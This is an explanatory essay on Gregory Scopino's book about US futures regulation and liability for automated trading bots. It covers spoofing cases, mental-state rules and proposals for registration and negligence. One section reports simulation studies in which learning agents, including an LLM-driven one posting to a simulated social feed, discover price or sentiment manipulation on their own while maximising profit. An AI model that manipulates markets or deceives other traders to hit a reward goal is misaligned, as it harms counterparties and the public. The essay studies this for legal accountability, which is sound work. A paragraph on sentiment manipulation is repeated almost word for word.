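# Gregory Scopino's "Algo Bots and the Law": futures regulation and responsibility for automated trading

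## The book, its author and the markets it covers

*Algo Bots and the Law* (2020) is a book by the American lawyer Gregory Scopino about how the United States regulates futures and other derivatives now that software places most of the orders. Derivatives are financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil or the level of an interest rate. The law on them developed when people did the trading. Brokers took customers' orders, traders shouted bids and offers across an exchange floor, and regulators often had to prove what a suspect had intended. Scopino asks how much of that law still works when a program replaces the trader, and what Congress and the regulators should change. "Algo bot" is his short name for an algorithmic trading robot.

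Scopino wrote the book while he was a Special Counsel at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures, most swaps and related derivatives, and an adjunct professor at Georgetown University Law Center. In the preface, he traces the book to six law review articles and a course on derivatives law that he taught at Cornell for four years with a senior CFTC official. He also states that he wrote in a personal capacity and that his conclusions are not the agency's. Before his policy work, he brought civil fraud and manipulation cases for the CFTC's Enforcement Division, and chapters 11 to 16 deal with what the agency must prove against a trader or a firm, and how.

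According to his Georgetown Law profile, he has since moved to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of stocks and investment funds, where he is a Senior Counsel working on mutual funds and investment advisers. The profile still lists artificial intelligence in finance as his research interest, but the newest publication on it is the 2020 book, so the book and the articles it draws on seem to remain his main statement on the subject.

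### Futures, and the law that governs them

A futures contract commits one party to buy, and another to sell, a set quantity of a commodity on a later date at a price they fix today. Traders call the buyer "long" and the seller "short". Suppose a trader buys one wheat contract, for 5,000 bushels at $6.00 a bushel. If the price for that delivery date rises to $6.40, the trader can sell an identical contract, which cancels the obligation, and keep 40 cents a bushel, or $2,000. A seller who has held the other side loses the same $2,000. If the price instead drops to $5.70, the buyer loses $1,500 and the seller gains it.

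Scopino (2015), in *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age*, quotes a federal court's remark that delivery is rare and that traders routinely take positions to speculate on the price. A wheat trader might want to move that price even slightly, because a one-cent change is worth $50 on a single contract and $50,000 on a thousand.

An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price within a set period. A swap is an agreement to exchange payments on regular dates, with each side's payment calculated differently. For example, one party might pay a fixed rate of interest on a notional $100 million for 20 years and receive a floating rate in return.

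The Commodity Exchange Act (CEA) is the federal statute that governs these markets. The CFTC administers it, writes regulations under it and brings civil cases against people who break it. The statute defines "commodity" to include nearly all goods, services and interests that people trade for future delivery, but not onions or box office receipts. Most futures trading must take place on exchanges that the CFTC regulates. CME Group, based in Chicago, is the biggest operator and owns several of them. The exchanges police their own members, and the CFTC has delegated the job of registering brokers and advisers to an industry body, the National Futures Association. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act brought swaps into this system, largely under the CFTC, and gave the agency new powers against fraud-based manipulation and disruptive trading practices.

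False futures prices can cost people who never trade. Businesses use futures prices as a guide to supply and demand, and those prices affect what households pay for bread and heating oil. Derivatives markets also influence the interest on mortgages and student loans.

### Electronic trading and automated trading

Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, uses a dictionary definition of an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem or reaching some end, especially by computer. An automated trading system (ATS) is a computer or program that automatically submits trades to an exchange or trading platform. He concentrates on systems that people build, program and supervise but that independently choose when and how to place or cancel an order. One of his examples is Dagger, a Citigroup system that traded in more than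 20 markets for the bank's clients. The bank's head of algorithmic products called it "self-learning", meaning that it adjusted its strategy as new numbers came in.

High-frequency trading (HFT) is one kind of automated trading, in which programs send and cancel orders faster than a person can think or react. An expert group advising the CFTC listed its attributes:

- algorithms that make decisions or handle orders without human direction of each transaction
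- technology that cuts response times, including computers housed close to the exchange's own
- high-speed connections for entering orders
- a constant heavy flow of orders, quotes and cancellations

A person needs at least 400 milliseconds to recognise and respond to something they see. By 2012, the fastest firms could execute a trade in under 10 microseconds, some 40,000 times faster. An automated system does not have to be fast, however. A program that adjusts a fund's holdings once a day, with nobody approving the orders, is an ATS but is not engaged in HFT.

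In the book's introduction, Scopino quotes Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, who said in 2013 that electronic trading made up over 91 percent of the futures market. That figure includes orders that a person decides on and types into a screen, so it doesn't measure how much trading is automated. A reader could easily mistake it for such a measure, because Gensler had just been describing automated systems that trade in milliseconds without human involvement.

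*Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) appears to contain the most recent official breakdown that separates the two. Haynes and Roberts, both CFTC researchers, sorted transactions on CME's exchanges into automated, manual electronic and non-electronic. The non-electronic category covers pit trades and large trades that two parties arrange directly. The table gives each category's percentage of volume for periods running from November to October. The bottom row adds up the product groups' shares of the whole market.

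| Product group | Automated, 2014–16 | Automated, 2016–18 | Manual electronic, 2016–18 | Non-electronic, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7 | 84.4 | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| Equities | 71.6 | 73.7 | 25.1 | 1.2 |
| Interest rates | 66.8 | 71.2 | 25.3 | 3.5 |
| Metals | 54.1 | 67.6 | 29.4 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 57.5 | 66.5 | 26.7 | 6.8 |
| Agriculture | 48.5 | 55.5 | 41.3 | 3.2 |
| Whole market | about 65 | about 70 | about 26 | about 4 |

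So about 96 percent of volume was electronic and about 70 percent was automated. These figures support Scopino's statement in the introduction that algo bots, not humans, make the majority of trades, though Gensler's figure alone would not have established it. People entering electronic orders by hand made up the difference, about a quarter of the market.

The automated share varied widely around these averages. In dairy futures, only 23 percent of volume was automated. In the E-mini S&P 500, a heavily traded stock index future, Haynes and Roberts found that software handled 77 percent of the volume in simple one-date contracts but 32 percent in spreads, which combine several contracts in one trade. The E-mini Nasdaq 100 was an exception to the trend, as its automated share fell even though its volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts. The data are now eight years old, and the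 current share could well be higher.

A bigger limitation for Scopino's purposes is that "automated" covers very different amounts of machine discretion. A program may choose only the timing, price or size of an order that a person wanted, or it may start the order itself. Haynes and Roberts do not separate these cases in their 70 percent figure. Automated systems also do not necessarily learn. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* (2025), most firms using machine learning or other predictive AI applied it to risk management, fraud detection, operations and compliance. The official figures do not show the market share of systems like Dagger, which revise their own strategies and raise the hardest legal questions in the book.

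### Why new technology might need new law

In his introduction, Scopino expects people to stop specifying that trading is algorithmic: "Algorithmic trading will simply be trading." He gives earlier examples of language changing with technology. Students once said they had written a paper "on a computer", a detail nobody would add now, and a hotel near his graduate school still had a sign offering colour television in every room. "Computer" itself used to be a job, and in 1890 the US Civil Service held an examination for it that covered penmanship and logarithms.

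This forecast about words matters because of what it implies for the rules. If software usually does the trading, a rule that fits only human traders will usually fail, and lawyers can't leave the problem to a few specialists in robots.

To argue for reform, Scopino relies on Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who has argued for a federal robotics commission. Calo told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2018 that AI's proponents tend to make two inconsistent claims, that the technology will change everything and that law and legal institutions should not change in response. Scopino agrees and says that changes in the derivatives markets will "undoubtedly" require changes in the law.

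Calo's argument is a good reply to people who hold both claims. It is weaker against someone who thinks the technology matters but that existing law is general enough to absorb it. A rule requiring firms to act reasonably, for instance, needs no amendment when they replace traders with programs, since a court can ask what a reasonable firm would do with a program. Scopino relies on such a rule later in the book. He therefore needs to list particular places where the present law fails, and he gives the most important in the introduction. Many claims for manipulation and disruptive trading require proof that some human being had a culpable mental state, which opens what legal scholars call the "accountability gap" when software misbehaves on its own. Scopino's opening sentence is also more careful than "undoubtedly" suggests, because he writes that automation and AI are making legal changes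 necessary "in some areas".

### How the book builds its case

The book's 19 chapters begin with background. Chapter 1 explains algorithms, machine learning and robots. Chapters 2 and 3 define derivatives, first as economic instruments and then as legal ones. Chapter 3 is the longest in the book, at about 95 pages, because the CEA never defines a futures contract, courts have disagreed about what counts as one, and a product's classification helps determine whether the CFTC or the SEC has authority over it. Chapter 4 covers financial technology, including virtual currencies.

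Chapter 5 describes the regulatory framework, and chapters 6 to 9 cover the market professionals subject to it, including floor traders and the brokerage firms that give customers access to the exchanges. Chapter 10 then discusses what happens when software performs those roles.

Chapter 11 ranks the states of mind that the law recognises, from strict liability, where intent is irrelevant, through negligence, recklessness and intent to specific intent. The next chapters apply this scale to manipulation (12), fraud (13), disruptive trading (14) and spoofing (15), which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can fill them. Chapter 16 considers whether firms' duty to supervise their business offers a way around the problem of intent. Chapter 17 covers flash events, which are very fast and severe price moves that can occur without any wrongdoer. Chapter 18 draws a comparison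 with European Union law, and a short conclusion follows.

In the preface, Scopino cites chapters 10, 16 and 17 as examples of where he goes beyond restating the law and joins the debate. Together they fill about 74 of the 466 pages of main text, and the first of them starts on page 248. Scopino defends this balance in the concluding chapter, writing that high-frequency trading, virtual currencies and algorithmic manipulation may be more fashionable topics, but readers need basic information about the existing rules to understand what technology is doing to these markets. That seems right for a newcomer. It also suits the argument, since showing a gap in the law requires first explaining what the law covers. The drawback is that the book is a treatise containing several proposals, and the reader has to assemble the case for reform from chapters that are far apart.

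According to the preface, the book has no "single, overarching thesis", but its main argument is that derivatives law places duties and blame on people, so some harmful conduct can escape it once software does the work of brokers and traders. Scopino argues that lawmakers and regulators should close those gaps with familiar tools: registration for those who develop the software, penalties for firms that supervise it carelessly, and an insurance-style fund for the damage from flash crashes.

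Cambridge University Press offers free access to the preface, the contents, the first ten pages of the introduction, the index and short chapter summaries, and charges for the rest. Two of Scopino's articles are free in full and follow the book closely. *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream*, in the Florida Law Review, has the same five-step scale of mental states as chapter 11 and nearly the same headings on supervision as chapter 16. *Preparing Financial Regulation*, in the Columbia Business Law Review, covers the professionals discussed in chapters 6 to 9 and proposes the wider registration that chapter 10 takes up. The articles are a good guide to his reasoning, but he had time to change his views before the book came out five years later. Chapter 16, for example, ends with a section on the limitations of failure-to-supervise claims, a heading that the Florida article lacks.

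## Whether manipulation law reaches a bot that no one told to manipulate

Under derivatives law, the same sequence of orders can be lawful or criminal, depending on the trader's state of mind. This creates the accountability gap that Scopino describes, and the size of the gap depends on which state of mind each kind of claim requires.

### Five states of mind and the claims that require them

In the Florida article, Scopino defines the five steps on his scale of mental states as follows:

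- Strict liability ignores the state of mind. Someone who should have registered with the CFTC and did not is liable even if it was an oversight.
- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would take. It is really a standard of conduct, since nobody has to show what the defendant was thinking.
- Recklessness is conduct so careless that the person can hardly have failed to realise what they were doing.
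- Intent means acting deliberately and knowing the nature of the act. An evil motive is unnecessary.
- Specific intent means acting in order to bring about a particular result.

The table matches the main claims to the lowest state of mind that will support them, following the article.

| Claim | Conduct | Minimum state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | Causing an artificial price | Specific intent to cause it |
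| Spoofing | Bidding or offering with a plan to cancel before execution | Intent |
| Wash trading | Buying and selling the same contract at about the same price, so that no risk changes hands | Intent, possibly specific intent |
| Fraud-based manipulation (CFTC Rule 180.1) | Using a deceptive scheme or misleading statement | Recklessness |
| Banging the close | Disrupting the closing minutes, typically with a burst of large trades | Recklessness |
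| Fraud on clients by a trading adviser or fund operator | Business practices that deceive the client | Negligence |
| Violating bids and offers | Buying above the lowest offer or selling below the highest bid | None |

Price manipulation is the oldest of these claims and the hardest to win. The CFTC must prove that the defendant could influence prices, that an artificial price existed, that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant specifically intended to cause it. An artificial price is one that does not reflect supply and demand, and it is difficult to prove that one existed. Intent is even harder to prove, because a trader can nearly always offer a commercial reason for a trade. Scopino cites a practitioner who observed that the agency has rarely sued without a "smoking gun" such as a recorded call or an email.

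Rule 180.1, which the CFTC adopted in 2011 under its new Dodd-Frank powers, made manipulation easier to prove. It copies the SEC's main anti-fraud rule and requires only recklessness and no effect on the price. But the CFTC stated that the rule does not cover negligence or inadvertent mistakes, and it rejected requests to add heightened supervision of algorithmic trading.

The rules in the bottom two rows of the table cover little of the problem of software in practice, even though neither requires a guilty mind. The ban on violating bids and offers does not apply where an exchange's computers automatically match the best prices, as they now generally do. The negligence rule protects only the clients of advisers and commodity pools (investment funds that trade derivatives), not the strangers on the other side of a trade.

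The negligence rule does matter for chapter 13, where Scopino distinguishes honest, unpredictable and criminally minded robots. The index entry for negligent fraud "as applied to robots" points to that chapter. A careless adviser could presumably be liable for an unpredictable robot that misled clients, even if nobody intended it to.

### Why the guilty mind must be human

The CEA applies to "persons", meaning human beings and business entities, and software is neither. A company can be guilty of manipulation, but courts look for its state of mind in the people who acted for it. Courts disagree about whether one employee must have the entire required mental state or whether a plaintiff may combine what several employees knew. Scopino thinks this disagreement hardly matters here, because under either approach every part of the mental state must come from a human.

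In chapter 11, *States of Mind*, Scopino (2020) introduces the subject with Isaac Asimov's fictional robot psychologist Susan Calvin, who has to determine whether a candidate for mayor is a robot. A court applying the CEA would have little need to examine a trading program's own aims, because only the aims and knowledge of its programmers, owners and operators count.

Automation therefore creates two problems, and the first is evidence. Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, told a Senate committee in 2014 that "algorithms don't brag on the phone". Human traders do, and in its case against the trading firm Optiver, the CFTC had recordings of traders discussing "hammering" the price of oil. The firm paid $14 million.

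Scopino is more interested in the other problem, where there is no human intent or recklessness to find. Suppose a self-learning system bangs the close, and no human wanted it to or recklessly ignored the risk that it would. Its trades would seem to be lawful, though the same trades would be illegal for a person who intended them.

It isn't obvious that this is a defect. The law already tolerates accidents by people. A pension fund that has to sell a large position near the close may push the price down without doing anything wrong. Scopino concedes that regulators could have legitimate reasons to punish only reckless or intentional conduct. The better argument for treating software differently is that a learning system will repeat a profitable distortion it stumbles on, because it learns from profit. A human accident usually costs the person money and doesn't recur.

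### Coscia, Sarao and the London Whale

Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the spoofing provision that Dodd-Frank added. He commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them in 2011. As Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017) explains, the software placed a small order on one side of the market and larger orders on the other. If the small order was to buy, the large sell orders made supply look plentiful and pushed the price down towards the small bid. The program then cancelled the large orders.

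The programs cancelled the large orders in milliseconds. According to Midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), they did so when a set time had passed, when a large order was partly filled, or when the small order was filled. In about ten weeks, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made roughly $1.4 million.

The proof of intent came from the software and its programmer, who testified that Coscia wanted the program to act "like a decoy" and to "pump the market". A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) gives his sentence as 36 months in prison. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, an opinion by Judge Ripple (2017).

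Coscia had argued that the provision was too vague because traders often cancel orders. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* quotes the court's answer, which distinguishes spoofers, who never intend their orders to be filled, from lawful traders, who cancel because of something that happens after they place an order.

This distinction depends on purpose more than it may appear to. Coscia's program also cancelled orders in response to later events, such as a partial fill. It was condemned because those events were chosen in order to withdraw any large order that was in danger of trading. The programmer could testify to that purpose. If a program had learned the same triggers by trial and error, no programmer could testify to why they were chosen. JD Supra's *First Ever Spoofing Conviction Upheld* similarly notes that the opinion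 gives no guidance for unusual strategies where similar evidence is missing.

Navinder Sarao, a British trader, is the other well-known defendant. Prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash of May 2010 by using an algorithm to spoof the market for stock index futures (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). He pleaded guilty in the United States in November 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. Again, the software carried out a strategy that a person had chosen.

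Scopino discusses a different kind of case, the London Whale, in chapter 13, on fraud, in connection with Rule 180.1. "London Whale" was the market's nickname for Bruno Iksil, a JPMorgan trader in London whose group held very large positions in credit derivatives. In 2013 the bank paid $100 million to settle a CFTC case over its heavy selling of one credit index at the end of February 2012. The CFTC found that the traders had recklessly used a manipulative device. It did not have to prove that they specifically intended to create an artificial price.

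So recklessness can cover conduct that the older manipulation claim probably could not. But the reckless people were traders who knew their own positions and decided to sell. None of the three cases shows how the law applies when a machine comes up with the strategy.

### One pattern of orders from three programs

Suppose three firms run programs that behave identically. Each program bids for 5 contracts, offers 500 for sale just above the market, waits for the price to dip, buys the 5 and cancels the 500. Each does this a thousand times a day.

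Anna commissioned her program to do exactly that. Like Coscia, she is liable for spoofing. Her scheme is deceptive and deliberate, so Rule 180.1 applies too. If the CFTC can show that the dips were artificial and that she caused them, it also has a price manipulation claim.

Ben bought his program from a vendor and never asked for decoys. His compliance officer has warned him twice that it cancels nearly every large order and that other traders are reacting to those orders. He ignores the warnings because the program makes money. That looks reckless, which is enough for Rule 180.1 but not for spoofing, which requires intent. A prosecutor would argue that someone who knows what his program does, and keeps running it for that reason, intends the cancellations, and this argument gets stronger the longer Ben runs the program.

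Carla's firm trained a learning system and told it only to maximise profit within a risk limit. Her staff tested it competently and found nothing wrong, but it learned the pattern after it went live. Nobody intended the cancellations or disregarded an obvious danger, so the spoofing, price manipulation and Rule 180.1 claims all fail. The CFTC can then only ask whether her firm supervised its business properly, which is the approach Scopino favours.

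Carla's protection may not last long. Once she reads the order logs, she knows what Ben knows. Refusing to read them is also risky, because one federal court has described recklessness as an "egregious refusal to see the obvious, or to investigate the doubtful". The gap therefore covers only patterns too subtle for a careful firm to recognise and the period before such a firm would notice, though a fast system can do a lot of trading in that time.

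### Whether a bot can learn to manipulate

When Scopino wrote the Florida article, Carla's case was mostly a thought experiment. Researchers have since built versions of it in simulated markets.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a trader with a stake in a benchmark, a figure calculated from market prices and used to settle other contracts. The other traders and some versions of the manipulator followed simple, partly random rules. Other versions learned their strategy by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained much more from the benchmark. The other traders lost, as would anyone outside the market who held the opposite side of the benchmark contracts. Total gains among those trading rose only when the manipulator's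 benchmark profit was counted.

That experiment gave the agent an outside reason to move the price. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied an agent without one. It had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could expect to profit only through its own effect on prices. Such profit was possible because an order ten times larger is known to move the price by less than ten times as much.

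An invented example shows why that can be profitable. Suppose an order for one contract moves the price by $1 and fills at 50 cents worse than the market price, while an order for four moves the price by $2 and fills at $2 per contract worse. Starting from a price of $100, a trader buys eight contracts one at a time, which costs $832 and raises the price to $108. The trader then sells four contracts at $106 each, which lowers the market price to $106, and the other four at $104 each. The sales bring in $840, a profit of $8. If an order for four had moved the price by $4, in proportion to its size, the last four would have sold for only $102 each and the trader would have broken even.

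Tsaknaki and colleagues gave their agent 21 trading periods and no description of how prices worked. They compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct form of the price equation but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. At intermediate volatility, the learning agent found profitable manipulation and outperformed the conventional method. The conventional method did better in calm markets because its estimates were very accurate, and both methods failed in highly volatile markets.

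This is fairly direct evidence for the possibility Scopino worried about, since the agent received a goal and found the manipulation on its own. The evidence is limited because the researchers proved in advance that their market contained something to exploit, and because the agent moved the price with real trades, not with orders meant to be cancelled. The closest legal claim would be price manipulation, which requires specific intent.

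A trading program may also be able to manipulate with words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), by the computer scientist David Byrd, a trading program controlled a language model that posted to a simulated social media feed read by other simulated traders. The program learned to raise its profit by adjusting the sentiment of the posts. Rule 180.1 covers misleading statements, but again only if a person made them intentionally or recklessly.

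A simulated trader learned to raise its profit by adjusting the sentiment of posts that the other simulated traders read. Rule 180.1 covers misleading statements, but only if a person made them intentionally or recklessly.

Not every simulation of this kind supports Scopino. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) produced manipulation-like behaviour by rewarding some of its traders for following momentum and for trading heavily. A firm that chose those rewards would have made a human decision that a court could examine, so its position would be closer to Anna's or Ben's than to Carla's.

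The experiments may also make recklessness easier to prove under existing law, because recklessness depends partly on how obvious a danger is. In 2015 a firm could plausibly say that it had never imagined a profit-seeking program teaching itself to manipulate. That is harder to say now, at least for a firm that trains such a program and does not test it for manipulation. This argument applies to Rule 180.1 and banging the close, but not to spoofing or price manipulation, for which recklessness is not enough.

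### Four ways to close the gap

The most conservative answer is to keep looking for intent in people and their code, as the court did in Coscia's case. Code can be better evidence than a trader's memory, since it shows what the program would do in situations that never arose. Investigators can also study a learned strategy. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, to check which signals its traders relied on. If Carla's large offers depended on whether a small bid was waiting on the other side, that would suggest the offers and the bid worked as a unit, but it wouldn't show what Carla knew.

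A more ambitious answer is to define intent so that software can have it. On one such definition, a program intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and was aiming at it. The last condition is the hard one to establish. A high cancellation rate isn't enough, because a program may aim to have its orders filled and cancel them only when prices move. A better test seems to be whether the program treats a fill as a success, as a market maker's generally would, or as a failure, as a spoofer's would. Testing whether the program would have chosen differently if it couldn't cancel would probably also catch honest market makers, who post prices on both sides and constantly update them.

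Even a perfect test would not show who should be held responsible for the wrongdoing it identified. It would still be useful in practice because a firm could run it before putting a system on the market. If the firm ignored a bad result, the firm itself would have a guilty state of mind.

Another option is to drop the intent requirement and judge only the conduct, since other traders lose the same money whether Anna's program or Carla's deceived them. Scopino quotes Caitlin Kline of the advocacy group Better Markets, who told a CFTC committee in 2014 that practices illegal for humans "should be equally illegal when done by computers". He also cites the law professor Charles Pouncy, who warned that a demanding intent requirement can protect wrongdoers, because they control the evidence of their own motives.

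However, the law currently defines manipulation largely by intent. One court has held that a legitimate transaction combined with an improper motive is manipulation. Without the motive, a regulator needs another way to distinguish a spoof from an ordinary cancelled order, or an artificial price from a merely unusual one. Shearer and Rauterberg could measure the harm by comparing simulated markets with and without manipulation, but a regulator can observe only what actually happened.

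The European Union has partly taken this approach. Scopino's index lists its Market Abuse Regulation "as strict liability offense" and has entries for its bans on spoofing, layering (stacking deceptive orders at several prices) and quote stuffing (flooding a market with orders). The label roughly fits the rules on trading but not the whole regulation. Article 12 prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it does not require intent. A trader can avoid liability by showing a legitimate reason and conformity with an accepted market practice. A person who spreads false information, however, is liable only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false.

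In the EU, a separate 2014 directive on criminal sanctions requires member states to treat market manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. Anna could therefore face prosecution, while Carla's firm could face an administrative penalty for the same orders.

That division seems the most promising of the four. It reserves prison for people who meant to deceive, and it gives a firm a reason to watch a system that nobody told to manipulate. Its drawback is that a regulator may penalise a firm that took every reasonable precaution. Scopino's own proposal avoids that problem by making liability depend on whether the firm was careless in supervising the people who ran the bot.

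## Who should answer for what a trading bot does

A claim for careless supervision works only against people and firms that have to register with the CFTC, so how much of the accountability gap these claims can close depends on who must register.

### What registration does

Scopino notes in the Columbia article that a federal appeals court called registration "the kingpin" of the CEA's machinery. Registration lets the CFTC see who is active in the markets and keep unfit people out. The statute lists eight serious grounds for refusing registration, such as a recent felony conviction for fraud, and fourteen lesser ones. Salespeople generally have to pass an industry exam. Registrants must take periodic ethics training and supervise their business.

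The main categories, with the numbers registered in 2013, were these:

| Category | Work | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| Futures commission merchant | Takes customers' orders and holds their money | 105 |
| Introducing broker | Finds customers or takes orders, but holds no customer money | 1,328 |
| Commodity trading advisor | Gives paid advice on derivatives or trades clients' accounts | 2,636 |
| Commodity pool operator | Raises money for a fund that trades derivatives | 1,811 |
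| Associated person | Sells for one of these firms or supervises people who do | 56,190 |

A firm's "principals", such as its directors and chief compliance officer, do not register separately but go through similar background checks. People with trading privileges on an exchange register as floor brokers if they trade for others and as floor traders if they trade for themselves.

Software cannot register because it is not a legal person. In a short summary of his article, Scopino points out that the fitness check would bar a human with a history of disruptive trading but not a program with the same record. That is true, but a registered firm is still responsible for supervising the people who run the program. Many firms that trade only their own money do not have to register at all, which is a bigger gap.

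### The 1989 indictments

Floor traders were once in the same position. They had no customers, so Congress saw little need to regulate them. In August 1989, federal prosecutors in Chicago announced indictments of 46 floor brokers and floor traders after an undercover FBI operation. The charges included prearranged trades and front running, in which a broker trades for himself before filling a customer's large order. Some floor traders had helped brokers cheat their customers, and in 1992 Congress required floor traders to register.

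According to Scopino, when a group outside the regulatory system turns out to be able to defraud customers or disrupt the market, Congress tends to bring it in. He thinks firms that trade their own money with automated systems should be next, because they can also do harm, even without customers.

The precedent is weaker than Scopino suggests in one respect, because Congress acted on evidence that floor traders had taken part in fraud, while he calls it "conceivable" that bots could break the rules without a human prompting them. He is stricter about evidence elsewhere in the article, where he doesn't recommend registering sellers of software that solicits customers because nobody has traced any harm to them. His case for registering trading firms is stronger when he relies on past events, such as malfunctions and deliberate manipulation by people using fast software.

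A background check is also better at finding dishonest people than badly trained programs. Registration would probably help most by imposing a duty to supervise on these firms.

### Supervision under existing law

That duty comes from CFTC Regulation 166.3, which the agency adopted in 1978. It requires registrants to "diligently supervise" their partners, officers, employees and agents, but the agency deliberately did not list the steps they must take. In the Florida article, Scopino concludes that the standard in the decisions is what a "reasonably prudent registrant" would have done. The CFTC can win by showing that a firm's supervisory system was inadequate or that the firm failed to follow it. It does not have to prove that anyone broke another rule, so it does not have to prove intent.

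The CFTC had already used the regulation against firms whose software caused harm. In 2011, it settled with FXCM, a retail currency dealer. Suppose a customer clicked to buy euros at $1.3000. If the price rose to $1.3002 before the order went through, the customer paid the higher price, but if it fell to $1.2998, the customer still paid $1.3000. This went on for more than two years. The CFTC did not allege fraud. Scopino suggests this may have been because guilty knowledge would have been hard to prove. FXCM still paid the agency a $6 million penalty and returned about $8.3 million to customers.

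An older settlement bears more directly on bots, whose orders can resemble a violation without being one. In 2001, the CFTC faulted a broker, LFG, for accepting pairs of orders that cancelled each other out and looked like wash trades. The agency concluded that the orders apparently were not wash trades, but that LFG should have asked about them.

Carla's firm has a learning system that taught itself to place decoy orders. If the firm were registered, the CFTC could ask whether it had automated alerts for suspicious patterns and whether anyone acted on them. In 2012, the agency penalised Open E Cry, a broker that had monitoring software capable of sending such alerts but had not set it up to do so. Overnight staff watching the screens missed a customer exploiting a pricing error in rouble futures.

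Scopino acknowledges that Regulation 166.3 has limits. It binds only registrants and affects other traders only through their brokers. Traders who lose money cannot sue under it. Most of the decisions involved some other violation, so the CFTC might struggle in court in a case without one. The cases above were settlements, which do not show what a judge would have accepted.

The regulation's vagueness is also a problem for firms. In 2013, the CFTC settled with FCStone, a broker that had lost about $127 million on one account's options position. The agency based the broker's duty to watch for such positions partly on a 2001 staff report. Scopino writes that when things go badly, the CFTC can probably find "sufficient rope with which to hang the registrant". He means this to show that the rule is flexible, but a firm would reasonably want to know the standard in advance.

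### What Scopino would change

In chapter 10, *Regulating Digital Intermediaries*, Scopino writes that software can do, or soon will be able to do, all the work of the professionals discussed in the preceding chapters. The Columbia article introduces its recommendations with the same premise, in nearly the same words.

Scopino would start by requiring firms to register if they use automated systems and have direct access to an exchange, meaning that their orders arrive without their broker's systems checking them first. Firms that are exchange members could register as floor traders. Others get direct access by trading under their broker's membership, and Congress might need to create a new category for them. He leaves open whether small users should be exempt.

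He would also widen two existing definitions. Anyone supervising software that does an associated person's work, such as soliciting customers, would count as an associated person. A programmer who designs or modifies a trading system for a registrant would count as a principal, because whoever writes the program that picks the trades has considerable influence over the firm.

The programs themselves would carry identification, which would help an exchange trace a malfunctioning system quickly. Scopino imagines this growing into something like registration for software, with proficiency standards and a way to disqualify unfit programs. The CFTC had already noticed a practical difficulty with labelling: one trading system may contain many algorithms, and someone has to decide which carries the label and how much change makes a new one. A system that revises its strategy every day would need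 constant relabelling, or its label would give little information about its current behaviour.

Scopino's most important proposal is a negligence standard. Congress would make the people responsible for a trading system liable in civil cases if they failed to take reasonable care to prevent it from breaking the rules. He prefers this to a test of intent because supervisors could otherwise escape liability by denying that they wanted anything illegal, and with self-learning software he thinks the denial would probably be true.

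The CFTC, perhaps with the industry, would publish best practices to define reasonable care. They might specify how long to test an algorithm before using it, how to monitor it, and when to shut it down with a kill switch. Someone who followed these practices would not be liable for conduct they could not have predicted or prevented.

The guidance would need to stay current. Some simulated traders have discovered manipulation by themselves. If the guidance did not include testing learning systems for this behavior, a firm could follow it and still miss a danger researchers already knew about.

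### A bought algorithm and a borrowed connection

Suppose Dan's small firm trades only its own money. It buys a learning algorithm from Elena's software company and connects to the exchange under its broker's membership. After some months, the algorithm starts buying heavily just before the close on days when a higher closing price would benefit the firm's other contracts. Nobody planned this or has noticed it yet.

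| Party | Existing law | Scopino's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Dan's firm | Probably need not register. Banging the close requires at least recklessness. | Registers, supervises its staff, and is liable if it was negligent. |
| The broker | Already registered. Must supervise the staff who monitor Dan's account. | Keeps that duty. |
| Elena's company | Probably a trading advisor, but may be exempt from registering. | Registration, if Congress closes the gap for sellers of algorithms. |
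| Elena's programmer | No separate duty to register. | Possibly a principal, if the work counts as being for a registrant. |
| The algorithm | Not a legal person. | Carries an identifier. |

Elena's position is the least certain. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court treated the sellers of a program that gave futures trading advice as trading advisors. But an advisor does not have to register if it has no authority over clients' accounts and does not tailor its advice to individual clients. The seller of an off-the-shelf algorithm could qualify for that exemption. Elena could also argue that she sold a component rather than advice.

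Under existing law, the CFTC's best target may be the broker, even though it neither wrote the algorithm nor profited from its position. Scopino's proposals would put more of the responsibility on Dan, who chose to run the algorithm and could switch it off. If Dan had followed good published guidance and the pattern was too subtle to catch, he would be excused too, and the traders who lost money would bear the loss.

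### Making the bot itself responsible

Scopino also considers whether the software could be made to behave ethically. He draws on Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who study machine ethics and argue that current systems could have "functional morality", an ability to recognise some moral features of a situation and respond to them. Scopino applies their three approaches to wash trading:

- A top-down system has the rule built in: do not trade with yourself.
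- A bottom-up system learns through experience, for example by meeting difficult situations in a simulated market.
- A virtue-based system starts with a general principle, such as that trades must be competitive, and infers that trading with itself at a set price would violate it.

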